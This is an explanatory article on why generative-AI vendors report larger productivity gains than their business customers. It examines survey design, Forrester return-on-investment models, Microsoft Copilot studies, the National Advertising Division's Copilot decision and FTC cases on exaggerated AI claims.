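# Why vendors claim larger productivity gains from generative AI than their customers report, and how to read the surveys

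## What a productivity claim measures and how large the gap is

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to instructions. Many companies have bought it since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly in the hope of higher productivity, meaning more output from the same hours of work. The firms that sell it publish figures showing large gains, but surveys of the firms that buy it usually find much smaller gains, and often none. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of the two sides using "productivity" for several different measurements.

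In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), a survey of staff at its business customers, workers reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that its Claude models cut the time an average task takes by about 80%. By contrast, nine in ten of the American, British, German and Australian executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

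All three figures could be true at once because they measure different things. OpenAI's is the time one person saves in a day, Anthropic's is the share of time saved on one task, and the executives' is a count of firms, which doesn't measure the size of any gain. A worker who gives Claude an hour's worth of such tasks each day finishes them in 12 minutes and saves 48, which is within OpenAI's range. If she then spends the 48 minutes on something her employer cannot sell, the executive who sees no change in productivity is also right.

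### Time saved, speed and output

Productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. For a whole firm, researchers often use revenue per employee, as the four-country survey did, according to Development Corporate. This measure is rough because it also goes up when a firm raises its prices or hands work to contractors.

Vendors more often quote a time saving, *s*, which is the share by which AI cuts the time a task takes. A task that takes *T* minutes without AI takes (1 − *s*)*T* minutes with it, so the speed-up factor, the time without AI divided by the time with it, is 1/(1 − *s*). For example, *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why*, a brief by the consultancy Bain & Company, reports that tax teams at Amazon used to need 26 minutes to process each change in value-added tax rules and now need two. That is a time saving of 92% and a speed-up factor of 13.

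| Time saving | Speed-up factor | Extra output if the freed time goes into more of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 33% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 80% | 5 | 400% |
| 90% | 10 | 900% |

"50% faster" can mean that the speed of work rises by half, so an hour's task takes 40 minutes (one third less), or that the time falls by half, so it takes 30. The difference is minor for small gains, since "10% faster" means a time saving of either 9% or 10%, but "80% faster" could mean 1.8 times as fast or 5 times as fast.

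Careful writers can also confuse a speedup with a time saving. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review of controlled trials, says in its summary that experienced programmers expected a "24% speedup" from AI, but in its main text that they forecast a 24% cut in completion time. These forecasts differ, because working 1.24 times as fast saves only 19% of the time. The review's other figures show that the programmers forecast a 24% cut in time. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it and about 56% longer than they had expected, which fits that forecast because 1.19 divided by 0.76 is about 1.57. Readers can often make this kind of check when a source gives more than one number.

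Averaging speed-up factors across tasks can overstate the overall gain. Suppose AI cuts one hour-long task to six minutes and leaves another hour-long task unchanged. The speed-up factors are 10 and 1, with a mean of 5.5, but the total time falls from 120 minutes to 66, a factor of 1.8.

A productivity gain can be measured for a task, a job or a whole firm. The worker with the hour of Claude-friendly tasks saves 80% of her time on those tasks, or 48 minutes, which is 10% of her eight-hour day. If a quarter of her colleagues do the same and the rest do not use AI, the firm saves 2.5% of all hours, and its output may rise by about that much or not at all. Readers often see figures from different levels side by side. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) compares that share of employees with the 37% of organisations that see an effect on operating profit. The contrast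 is real, and McKinsey, the consultancy whose survey supplied the 37%, called the gap between individual gains and enterprise impact "striking", as *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (Kelly, 2026) reported. But the 80% is a share of people who feel quicker and the 37% is a share of organisations with more profit, so subtracting one from the other gives no meaningful figure.

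### Asking, timing and computing from accounts

Every number so far depends on an estimate of the counterfactual, which is how long the same work would have taken without AI. The estimate is necessary because a worker writes a given report only once, with the tool or without it. Ways of obtaining a productivity figure differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

The easiest way to measure a productivity gain is to ask the person who used the tool. In such a self-report, the user estimates the gain by remembering or imagining how the work would have gone without the tool. OpenAI's figure for minutes saved per day is a self-report. Anthropic's figure is similar, except that Claude estimated how long people would have needed. Self-reports can cover any sort of work, including work that leaves no trace in a computer system, but they are only as accurate as the respondent's sense of time.

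Researchers can instead time the work or count its output. *AI productivity gains are closer to 10% than 10x*, a LeadDev article by a member of the analytics firm DX, reports a count of pull requests, the bundles of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. DX tracked them at more than 400 companies whose use of AI rose sharply between November 2024 and February 2026. The median company's throughput rose by 7.76%, while the article notes that engineering leaders often hear claims of 3x or 10x. A tenfold speed-up means a time saving of 90%, whereas 7.76% more output in the same hours corresponds to a saving of about 7%. Pull requests vary in size, and DX compared the companies with themselves at an earlier date, so the result also reflects anything else that changed in those fifteen months. DX calls the measure imperfect.

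Computing from accounts means taking revenue, costs or profit and working out what AI contributed. Accounts include what timing a single task misses, such as the time colleagues spend checking AI's output and the projects that failed. They also include the effects of everything else that happened to the firm that year. Many figures that seem to come from accounts are actually survey answers. McKinsey's 37%, for example, is the share of its 1,719 respondents, in 97 countries, who said that AI had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, as TechInformed reported. It is doubtful that many firms could have looked this up. In a survey of 2,005 executives in 17 industries by Genpact, a company that sells AI services, only 15% said their organisations had fully connected AI spending to specific lines of profit and loss (Mills, 2026, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge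 Begins After Deployment*).

The best estimate of the counterfactual comes from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. With enough participants, the groups have similar average skill, enthusiasm and workload, so the group without AI shows roughly what the other would have done without it. Lobentanzer describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, of two AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. The 238 physicians, from 14 specialties, got Microsoft's DAX, Nabla, or neither. Nabla cut the time physicians spent in notes by 9.5% relative to the group without a scribe, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. For DAX the cut was 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase.

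A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. DAX's interval includes zero, so Lobentanzer reports no statistically significant effect, but it also includes a saving of 9%, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, and roughly 15% of those who had one never used it. The trial therefore measured the effect of *offering* a scribe, which is what a hospital pays for, while a vendor's figure for minutes saved per visit describes the effect of using one.

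### Promised and realised gains

The scribes are also one of the few cases in which a vendor's figure and independent measurements cover the same product. Microsoft publicised an average saving of five minutes per clinician per encounter for DAX. A separate study of 99 clinicians, which compared DAX users with matched peers, found that time spent on documentation in the electronic record fell from 5.3 minutes per patient to 4.5, a saving of about 46 seconds. A five-minute saving would have left 18 seconds to document each patient. So Microsoft's figure either is far too high or covers much more than time in the record, and Lobentanzer thinks that vendors' minutes refer to the broader workflow. But the clinicians' after-hours work in the record increased, which is hard to reconcile with a large saving elsewhere in the day.

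That comparison still uses two different groups of users. The best evidence would come from asking the same buyers what the vendor promised and what they got. The research firm Gartner (2025) came closest, in a survey of 413 marketing-technology leaders between June and August 2025. Of those piloting or running AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, 45% said vendors' agents fell short of the business performance their companies had expected from the promises. The yes-or-no answer does not distinguish a vendor that promised a 50% gain and delivered 40% from one that delivered nothing. Half the respondents also said their own organisations lacked the technical readiness to deploy agents, so some of the shortfall may have come from the buyers.

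Bain's survey reports the size of cost savings, but it compares them with buyers' own targets, not vendors' claims. The survey, finished in April 2026, covered executives at 951 companies in nine sectors, each with more than $100 million in revenue, according to Carrier Management (2026). The brief opens with the finding that 37% of companies aimed to cut costs by 11% to 20%, while nearly 40% of those that measured their results cut them by 10% or less. The gap looks large partly because these figures cover different bands of savings. It is smaller when the same bands are compared.

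| Cost reduction | Companies that targeted it | Companies that achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 25% | 40% |
| 11% to 20% | 37% | 29% |
| 21% to 30% | 17% | 10% |

The share of companies in the lowest band was 15 percentage points higher for results than for targets, and the remaining fifth of companies lie outside these bands on both sides. If the average in each band is its midpoint, the typical target was about 14% and the typical result about 11%, a shortfall of around a fifth. This rough calculation leaves out companies that never measured their savings, whose results may well be worse. The survey also covers older automation, so the shortfall can't be attributed to generative AI alone.

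Other surveys compare results with expectations without giving the size of either. Executives in Genpact's survey said that on average 49% of the AI initiatives they had funded over 24 months delivered the expected value. In a survey of 400 senior decision makers by ISG (2025), a technology research and advisory firm, one initiative in four was meeting expectations for revenue. A year later, *AI Value Is Everywhere Except for in the Outcomes* (Jones, 2026) reported from newer ISG research that measures of adoption and model performance were mostly beating buyers' expectations, while productivity and financial results were below them. *AI Is Starting to Pay Off* (2026), a release from the consultancy BCG, reports in its headline that almost half of companies now generate value with AI, though a company can generate value and still get less than it expected.

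No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the same buyers both how large a gain the vendor promised and how large a gain they got. The gap therefore has to be inferred from separate studies of different people, and its size depends on which figures are compared. It is about a fifth when measured against the buyers' own targets, and a factor of more than six between Microsoft's figure of five minutes and the measured 46 seconds.

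### Three explanations

One explanation is that vendors overstate the gains. They choose which tasks to study and which customers to quote, and they profit from reporting large gains. If this is the main cause, an independent team that times the same product on the same task should find a smaller gain than the vendor did, even in a test that leaves out how companies are run.

Another explanation is that the gains on tasks are real but customers have not yet reorganised their work to use them. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies have given workers the tools but have not worked out what to do next. Jones compares this with the electrification of factories, which began in the mid-1890s but did little for manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, because owners first attached electric motors to plants laid out for steam. *AI and jobs. A review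 of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds modest effects in labour-force surveys and administrative data and larger ones in experiments, and likewise attributes the difference to slow organisational change. If this explanation is right, the gap should narrow with time, and firms that redesigned their processes should be ahead. The surveys so far conflict. BCG describes a marked improvement over a year, but the share of McKinsey's respondents who see a contribution to profit hardly changed. Bain, which writes that "The technology worked. The value didn't arrive", favours this explanation, as do BCG, Genpact and ISG. All four sell advice or services to companies that are reorganising, so they have a commercial interest in it.

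The remaining possibility is that the two sides correctly measure different quantities. The most direct evidence comes from *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a representative survey of Korean workers that covered both the time AI saved them and the change in their output. The correlation between the two was 0.008. Workers who saved a lot of time were no more likely to produce more than workers who saved little, and the paper attributes part of the gap between time saved and output to leisure on the job. If that holds elsewhere, a vendor's figure for minutes saved could be accurate and still be almost no guide to output. This would not rule out the reorganisation account, because, according to the paper, firms will probably have to change what they reward to turn saved time into output. In that case, the Korean workers' saved time is a gain that their employers have not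 yet realised.

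## How vendors produce their figures

Vendors' productivity figures usually come from a story about one customer, a survey of the product's users, a return-on-investment study that the vendor paid for, or a survey of the vendor's own staff. A vendor can get a large number from any of these without inventing anything, because the number depends on choices that the headline leaves out, such as which customer to feature and how to value an hour of an employee's time. Many of the examples below involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Microsoft has described its methods in some detail, and the American advertising industry's self-regulator looked into its claims in 2025.

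### Customer stories

A customer story needs a satisfied customer, a task that used to be slow and an estimate of how long it took. Constellation Research's *Team Air Distributing Brings AI Agents to Everyday Work* is a typical example. Staff at Team Air could spend 15 to 20 minutes finding an item at another location or checking a customer's credit, sometimes by phoning other branches. AI agents in Infor's software now find the answer in about 60 seconds, and the main reported saving is 2,000 hours a year.

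To save 2,000 hours at 14 to 19 minutes per look-up, the staff would have to make between 6,300 and 8,600 look-ups a year, or 25 to 34 every working day. That is plausible for a company with several branches. But the calculation also assumes that every look-up used to take the full 15 to 20 minutes, and Constellation writes only that employees "could" spend that long. If a colleague could have answered in two minutes, the agent saved one minute. The 2,000 hours are roughly one full-time job, spread across the staff in pieces of less than 20 minutes.

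Vendors choose which customers to feature after the results are in, and a Microsoft trial gives an idea of how much this can matter. *3 Key Insights from Real-World Research on AI Usage* describes how Microsoft randomly assigned 6,317 employees of 58 customers to work with or without Copilot, then compared the two groups' email, meetings and documents. Its summary graphic shows three results, each from a different company. The Decoder's *AI boosts workplace productivity, but effects vary by role* gives averages across companies for what appears to be the same trial.

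| Measure | Microsoft's graphic (one company each) | Average across companies |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading email | 31% less, at a consumer goods company | 4% less |
| Documents | 58% more created, at a law firm | 10% more created and edited |
| Time in meetings | 16% less, at a consulting firm | Up at some companies, down at others |

Some companies probably did get more out of Copilot than others, but chance alone would also produce a few impressive results. With about 109 employees per company, only some of whom had Copilot, the estimate for any one company is imprecise. If Copilot had exactly the same effect at all 58 companies, the highest estimate would be about 2.3 standard errors above the true effect, where a standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. If the true effect were a 4% cut in email time and the standard error were 10 percentage points, the best-looking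 company would show a cut of about 27%. Microsoft says that some organisations saw more impact than others and that many saw no statistically significant effect, but it gives no company name or margin of error with the 31% figure.

A figure preceded by "up to" gives only a maximum. Forrester's *Total Economic Impact of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), a study of small and medium-sized businesses, projects that Copilot will increase revenue "by up to 6%". A gain of 0.5%, or no gain at all, would be consistent with that projection.

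### Surveys of users

A survey of users covers many customers instead of one, but the vendor still decides who counts as a user, what to ask them and how to turn their answers into a number. The survey in Microsoft's *Copilot's Earliest Users Teach Us About Generative AI at Work* ran in October 2023 and covered 297 people at companies in Copilot's early-access programme. Microsoft left out anyone who had used Copilot for less than three weeks, and it asked about a particular program only if the person used Copilot in that program every day or every week. So when Microsoft reports that "85% of users said Copilot helps them get to a good first draft faster", it is counting only people who used Copilot in Word at least weekly, and not those who tried it there and stopped.

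Many questions in these surveys ask whether respondents agree with a statement, so the answers show what percentage agree but not how large the gains are. In Google Cloud's *ROI of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 2,400 senior executives, 86% agreed that AI drives cost-efficient growth. An executive could agree without having calculated any growth.

Microsoft asked its early users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from six bands, which ran from zero minutes to more than an hour. Microsoft scored each answer at the bottom of its band, so a person who chose 11 to 30 minutes counted as 11. This lowers the average, which came to 14 minutes a day. But no band allowed for time lost, so a user whom Copilot slowed down, like the programmers in the trial that Lobentanzer reviewed, could only answer zero.

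The savings were also uneven. Microsoft reported that 22% of users saved more than 30 minutes a day. Scored at 31 minutes or more each, they contributed at least 6.8 minutes of the 14-minute average, or roughly half, and the other 78% averaged at most about nine minutes a day. A company that buys licences for everyone may not get 14 minutes from each person, even if the survey was accurate, because its enthusiasts probably had licences already.

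A vendor's survey can also exclude non-users. For its annual workplace survey, Microsoft (2026) sampled 20,000 workers in ten countries, all of whom already used AI. OpenAI likewise surveyed only its own customers' staff.

### Commissioned return-on-investment studies

Buyers want a figure in dollars, and vendors often hire a consultancy to produce one. The consultancy Forrester sells a standard product for this purpose, the Total Economic Impact study. Forrester (2025), which Microsoft commissioned on Microsoft 365 Copilot, reports a three-year return on investment of 116%. This is the benefits ($36.8 million) minus the costs ($17.1 million), divided by the costs.

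Forrester interviewed 16 decision-makers at 12 organisations and surveyed 367 more who had experience of Copilot. Microsoft provided the customer names for the interviews but did not take part in them. A third party ran the survey double-blind, which normally means that respondents don't know who is paying and the sponsor doesn't know who they are. This design removes some of the pressure to please Microsoft. But everyone interviewed or surveyed worked at an organisation that was using Copilot, so companies that had tried it and given up had little chance of affecting the result.

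Forrester then invented a company, the "composite organization", with $6.25 billion in annual revenue and 25,000 employees, of whom 3,000 get Copilot in the first year, 6,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third. The 116% is this company's return. The company resembles the interviewees' organisations more than the survey respondents'. Nine of the 12 organisations in the interviews had at least 50,000 employees, while 55% of the survey's respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 5,000.

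The model has three groups of benefits. Additional sales are worth $14.8 million over the three years, staff time saved is worth $18.8 million, and faster training of new staff and fewer resignations are worth $3.2 million. The time saved in the first year comes from one line of multiplication:

2,010 users × 9 hours a month × 12 months × $38 an hour × 50% = $4,124,520

The 2,010 users are the 3,000 people with licences minus those in sales, marketing and customer service, whose gains the model counts as sales. The nine hours are self-reported, from the interviews and the survey. Multiplying by 12 months assumes that every licence holder, including any who never open the tool, saves nine hours a month from the first month. The $38 is an average employee's annual cost of $79,650 divided by 2,080 working hours. The 50% is the pass-through, the share of saved time that workers put to productive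 use. Forrester calls it the "productivity recapture rate" and labels it a standard of its method, but did not measure it at Microsoft's customers.

Forrester's estimate is more cautious than multiplying all the hours saved by the full wage, which would give $8.2 million for the same line. But Forrester counts the $4.1 million as a reduction in expenses, although the composite company does not cut jobs to reduce its payroll. The company gains that amount only if its staff produce something worth $38 in each recaptured hour. In the Korean survey described earlier, the time workers saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output.

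The result depends heavily on the 50% rate. If that rate changes for both users' time and the training of new staff, and everything else in the model stays the same, the three-year return changes as follows.

| Share of saved time that becomes output | Three-year return |
|---|---|
| 0% | −1% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 50% (Forrester's assumption) | 116% |
| 100% | 232% |

Forrester's estimate of nine hours saved a month matters almost as much. It amounts to about 25 minutes per working day, whereas Microsoft's early users reported saving 14 minutes, or nearly five hours a month. Using five hours lowers the return from 116% to 67%. Five hours may be too low, because the early users had an older version of Copilot and Microsoft scored their answers conservatively. But Forrester's figure covers all licence holders, and it is nearly twice what Microsoft's survey found among enthusiasts.

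Forrester adjusts for risk by cutting the three groups of benefits by 10% or 15% and raising the costs by 5% or 10%. It bases these adjustments on a triangular distribution, which is a range of possible outcomes with a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. Without them, the return would be about 162%. The adjustments allow for uncertainty about what the interviewees reported, but not for the customers whom nobody interviewed. An adjustment of 10% is also small compared with the effect of using another survey's hours.

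A model like this one easily produces a positive return because the licence price is low. Copilot's list price of $30 a month equals the cost of 47 minutes of work at $38 an hour. If half the time saved is recaptured, a user has to save 95 minutes a month, or between four and five minutes per working day, to cover the licence. Forrester does include costs that a vendor might prefer to leave out. Licences are only a third of the total cost, and the largest item is 16 hours of training and experimentation for each new user, valued at the full $38 an hour. The model has no separate line for the time people spend checking Copilot's output, so the nine hours account for it only if the interviewees subtracted it.

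A high return on a small cost can also be a small gain for the company. In the third year, when 10,000 people have licences, the time saved is worth $13.7 million, or 0.24% of the composite company's expenses. An executive could earn a good return on Copilot and truthfully report no noticeable change in productivity. The sales gains would be easier to see, since the model has them reach about 2.5% of revenue by then. But they rest on decision-makers' estimates, such as a rise in the share of deals won from 20% to 20.5%. A new competitor or a price change could easily move that share by half a percentage point, and it is hard to see how the interviewees could have isolated Copilot's effect.

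Forrester warns that it makes no assumptions about the return other organisations will get, and advises readers to use their own estimates in its framework. It also states that it kept editorial control, although Microsoft reviewed the study. Vendors tend to leave these warnings out when they announce the results. For example, SalesTechStar's *Forrester Study Finds Zip's AI Platform Delivers 386% ROI*, which announces a study commissioned for the procurement software company Zip, states that Zip delivers that return "for large enterprises". Buyers also can't use these percentages to rank products, because each study, including Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Microsoft's Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), has its own composite organisation.

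Forrester is less enthusiastic in its own research. The announcement of its report *Three Years Into GenAI, Enterprises Are Still Chasing Its True Transformative Value* (2026) lists "marginal productivity gains" among the things that limit the effect of AI on companies. This does not strictly contradict the 116% figure, since a gain of 0.24% of expenses is marginal and can still repay a $30 licence. But a buyer who sees only the 116% would not guess that Forrester considers the productivity gains marginal.

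### Surveys and tests of the vendor's own staff

Vendors can study their own employees quickly and cheaply. Microsoft surveyed 133 of its salespeople who used Copilot for Sales, a version of Copilot for people who manage customer accounts. On average they reported saving 90 minutes a week, and 83% said it made them more productive.

The claimed ninety minutes is modest, at just under 4% of a 40-hour week. Even so, the sample biased the answer upward, because it included only people who used the tool at least weekly, and they worked for the company that makes it and had an interest in its success. The wording also favoured a high answer, because Microsoft asked "How much time do you save per week by using Sales Copilot?", which presupposes a saving. A neutral question would ask whether the tool had changed how long the work took, and in which direction.

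Microsoft also ran timed tests on its employees. It asked 60 of them to summarize a 35-minute meeting they had missed. Those with Copilot took 11 minutes and 13 seconds, and those without it took 42 minutes and 34 seconds, so Microsoft reported that Copilot users were nearly four times as fast. The Copilot users' summaries included 11 of 15 important details, compared with 12 in the other group.

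Two features of this test push the factor up. The people without Copilot received the recording and a transcript, and their average time suggests that most of them played the recording through. Someone who misses a real meeting might instead skim the transcript, ask a colleague or do nothing, and Copilot would save much less time compared with any of those. Microsoft also put people in the Copilot group if they already had access to Copilot in Teams, rather than assigning the groups at random, so that group may have had more practice with it. These features matter mainly when people repeat "4x faster" as a fact about meetings or work, rather than about catching up on recordings.

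Microsoft's figure for its customer service department is more useful because the agents did their ordinary work and did not have to estimate their own speed. Microsoft compared 6,500 support agents who had Copilot with 5,000 who did not, between April and July 2023, and found that those with Copilot spent 12% less time on each case. The gain is much smaller than in the meeting test, and it is probably closer to what another company's support department could expect.

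Vendors sometimes publish survey results that combine their own staff with customers. According to Microsoft's *The 11-by-11 Tipping Point*, the company's continuing survey of Copilot use covers both Microsoft employees and early users at other companies. That survey produced the only productivity figure on which an American regulator has given a reasoned opinion.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot decision

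The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, checks whether companies can support the claims in their advertisements. It opened a case on Microsoft's Copilot as part of its routine monitoring. The case closed on 30 May, and the decision (National Advertising Division, 2025) covers six claims about productivity and returns, along with several about what Copilot can do. The numbers in four of the six match studies that Microsoft ran or paid for.

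| Claim on Microsoft's website | Probable origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Completing everyday tasks 29% faster" | Timed test of 147 freelancers on three tasks | Withdrawn |
| "Writing a first draft 43% faster" | One of the three tasks, a blog post | Withdrawn |
| "Daily Time Saved: 420 hours" | Unclear; the claim has no number of users | Withdrawn |
| 71% say Copilot saves time on mundane tasks | Survey of 297 early users | Withdrawn |
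| "112% to 457% projected ROI" over three years | Probably a Forrester projection | Withdrawn |
| 67%, 70% and 75% say they are more productive after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks | Survey of 885 users | Discontinue, or disclose the basis |

Microsoft told the NAD during the inquiry that it had removed the first five claims in the ordinary course of business and would not use them again. The NAD therefore did not judge them on their merits, and it neither upheld the "29% faster" claim nor found it false. For compliance purposes, it treats the five claims as though it had recommended withdrawing them and Microsoft had agreed.

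The withdrawn 29% claim comes from a laboratory test that simulated part of a working day. Microsoft recruited people through the freelance marketplace Upwork, gave some of them Copilot, and asked everyone to search for information, summarise a recorded meeting and write a blog post. The Copilot group finished in 29 minutes and 42 seconds and the other group in 42 minutes and 6 seconds, with about equal accuracy. That is a time saving of 29% and a speed-up factor of 1.42, which a less scrupulous company could have advertised as "42% faster". The word "everyday" is the claim's weak point, because Microsoft chose three tasks of a kind that Copilot does well, and an employee's ordinary day contains many others.

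For the blog post alone, the times were 8 minutes 12 seconds and 13 minutes 48 seconds, a saving of 41%. The advertised 43% matches the times rounded to 8 and 14 minutes. The error is small, but it shows that an advertised number can be less precise than the study behind it.

Readers can't interpret the 420 hours without knowing the number of users. If each person saved 14 minutes a day, as Microsoft's early users reported, it would take 1,800 people to save that much in a day.

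The projected return is the most telling of the five. It probably came from Forrester (2024), a study that Microsoft commissioned soon after Copilot's launch. Forrester modelled low, medium and high outcomes for a composite organisation before many customers had any results. The projected returns ranged from 112% to 457%, or $2.12 to $5.57 back for each dollar spent. A year later, after interviewing customers who had used Copilot, Forrester estimated a return of 116%, near the bottom of that range. The two composites differ, so this is only a rough check on the projection, but the customers' experience did not support the upper end.

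The NAD did judge the sixth claim. Microsoft supported it with a survey in which 885 users at companies rated their agreement with statements about Copilot on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey covered three groups of users, who had used Copilot for three to six weeks, seven to ten weeks, and more than ten weeks. The percentages in the advertisement accurately reported their answers.

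The NAD objected that the users had described perceived productivity, not actual productivity. It reasoned that people generally know Copilot is meant to be a productivity tool, and that this knowledge may bias their answers. Microsoft replied that users have to perceive a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it. The NAD accepted that the survey showed perceived productivity, but not that this supported the advertisement.

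Microsoft had written that users "say" they are more productive, which looks like an accurate description of a survey. The NAD held that a claim with specific percentages and numbers of weeks was still objective despite that word. It relied on the general principle that a literally true claim can mislead in context. This is debatable, because a careful reader of "75% of users say" knows that it refers to opinions, and if "say" isn't enough, it is unclear what a vendor may write about an opinion survey. The NAD allowed Microsoft to keep the claim if it disclosed the basis for it.

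A stronger objection, which the NAD did not raise, is that the three groups contained different people, though the claim reads as if the same users became more productive over time. Suppose that 67 of every 100 new users feel more productive and nobody changes their mind. If 11 of the other 33 stop using Copilot by the tenth week, 67 of the remaining 89 feel more productive, which is 75%. The rise from 67% to 75% could therefore come entirely from unimpressed users giving up.

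Microsoft also argued that its buyers were not easily misled. It said the claims were aimed at IT managers and business decision-makers, most of whom were already customers and typically spent about nine months in a sales process where they could question an account manager. The NAD answered that the website was open to the public and that its audience included business people without technical knowledge. It wrote that businesses too are entitled to accurate advertising, and that a sales process can't correct a misleading claim that drew the customer into it. Most vendors of workplace AI also sell to companies and could make the same argument as Microsoft.

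The NAD found reasonable support for Microsoft's claims that Copilot can summarise documents and draft new content. It recommended changing the claim that Copilot works "seamlessly" across a user's data, because the Business Chat feature produced only text, which users had to copy into Word or PowerPoint. In its reply, Microsoft welcomed the findings on functionality and disagreed with those on phrasing and implied claims, but promised to follow the recommendations, as BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) also records.

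The practical effect was small. Microsoft's page still gives the 67%, 70% and 75%, but now attributes them to a "consumer perception study" and notes that users reported the results. Microsoft's *Which Jobs Have an AI Advantage* describes the same survey without the word "perception". News reports also don't change when the vendor edits its page. The Decoder's *Eleven minutes a day is enough for an AI breakthrough, Microsoft says* still reports that after eleven weeks most users noticed significant improvements in key areas of their work.

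### The law on advertising claims

The NAD's decisions are recommendations, but the law applies the same standard. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about its product before publishing it. Making a claim without one is an unfair and deceptive practice under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, even if the claim later proves true, though the FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case.

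What counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement mentions its evidence, such as by saying "studies show", the company must have at least that level of evidence. The rule also covers implied claims. The law firm Kelley Drye adds in *Advertising and Marketing Standards* that a typical consumer should be able to expect the advertised results under normal conditions. By that test, a story about the best of 58 customers is a risky basis for a general promise.

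The Commission has applied these principles to AI products, mostly in cases far more blatant than Microsoft's. The case closest to a productivity claim was against Air AI, which sold small businesses a telephone agent that it said could replace sales staff. According to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025), this may have been the first American consumer protection case about claims that AI can replace employees. The Commission alleged that the agent often could not place calls, schedule appointments or take down an email address, and that customers had to write out answers to every possible question in advance.

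The FTC's case against Air AI was mostly about the company's promises of earnings and refunds. In its August 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that some customers had lost as much as $250,000. It later announced a settlement with an $18 million judgment, of which the defendants owe $50,000 because they could not pay the full amount. The order bans them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence.

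The Workado case is a better precedent for a numerical claim. Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the Commission found it was 53% accurate, according to the law firm Benesch. The order requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes a claim and to keep its test data, as Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* explains. Accuracy on a set of texts is much easier to check than a productivity gain, because measuring the gain requires estimating what would have happened without the tool.

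In May 2026 the FTC acted against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms over "Active Listening", a service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the tool did not exist and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers. Its final orders (FTC, 2026) require them to pay $930,000. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the thirteenth case about exaggerated AI claims since 2024. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so the FTC evidently agrees with the NAD that business buyers deserve protection.

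None of these cases involved a vendor that overstated how much time an AI assistant that worked would save. Enforcement seems to have slowed, since DLA Piper had counted twelve cases by August 2025 and only one more by the following May. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) describes the Commission's main new proposal on AI, which concerns developers who alter their models' outputs to satisfy state laws and has little to do with claims about capability. For now, a vendor that quotes a favourable but real study runs little legal risk, so buyers have to examine the figures themselves.

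### The vendors' side

A company that launches a new kind of product has only early users to ask. Their experience shows what the product can do for people who have learned to use it, and a buyer who plans to train staff may care more about that than about the average. Microsoft makes this argument about its trial. Across the whole sample, employees with Copilot read six fewer emails a week than those without it, but heavy users read 18 fewer. Microsoft concludes that many companies saw no significant effect because employees didn't use Copilot enough. This may be right, but the trial can't prove it, because licences were assigned at random but employees chose how much to use them. People whose inboxes were easiest to summarise may have used Copilot most.

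Vendors also publish results that do not help them sell. Microsoft disclosed that summaries written with Copilot were slightly less complete, and that 16% of the people who saved more than half an hour a day spent the time on more meetings. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) assigns "hours saved" to the first phase of AI in business and focuses instead on redesigned workflows.

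*Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (Forlini, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reported that OpenAI had published research finding no correlation between the use of AI and revenue per employee. This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT. The figures show that companies with higher revenue per employee did not go on to use ChatGPT more, but they can't show whether using it raised revenue. Forlini also noted that two of the contributors were paid contractors for OpenAI.

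Microsoft's best argument is probably that perceived benefit drives use, because staff who don't feel that a tool helps them will stop opening it. Some of Microsoft's questions measure that feeling quite well. For example, 77% of early users said they would rather have Copilot than a free lunch every week. Microsoft valued the lunches at about $40 a month, more than the $30 price of a licence. The choice was hypothetical, but it did not require anyone to estimate minutes. These answers can help a buyer predict whether staff will keep using the tool, but they indicate how much more work staff will get done only if people can judge how much time it saves them.

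## Why people misjudge the time AI saves them

A worker who is asked how much time AI saved her has to remember how long the work took with AI and estimate how long it would have taken without it. She can check her memory against a calendar, but she has no way to check her estimate.

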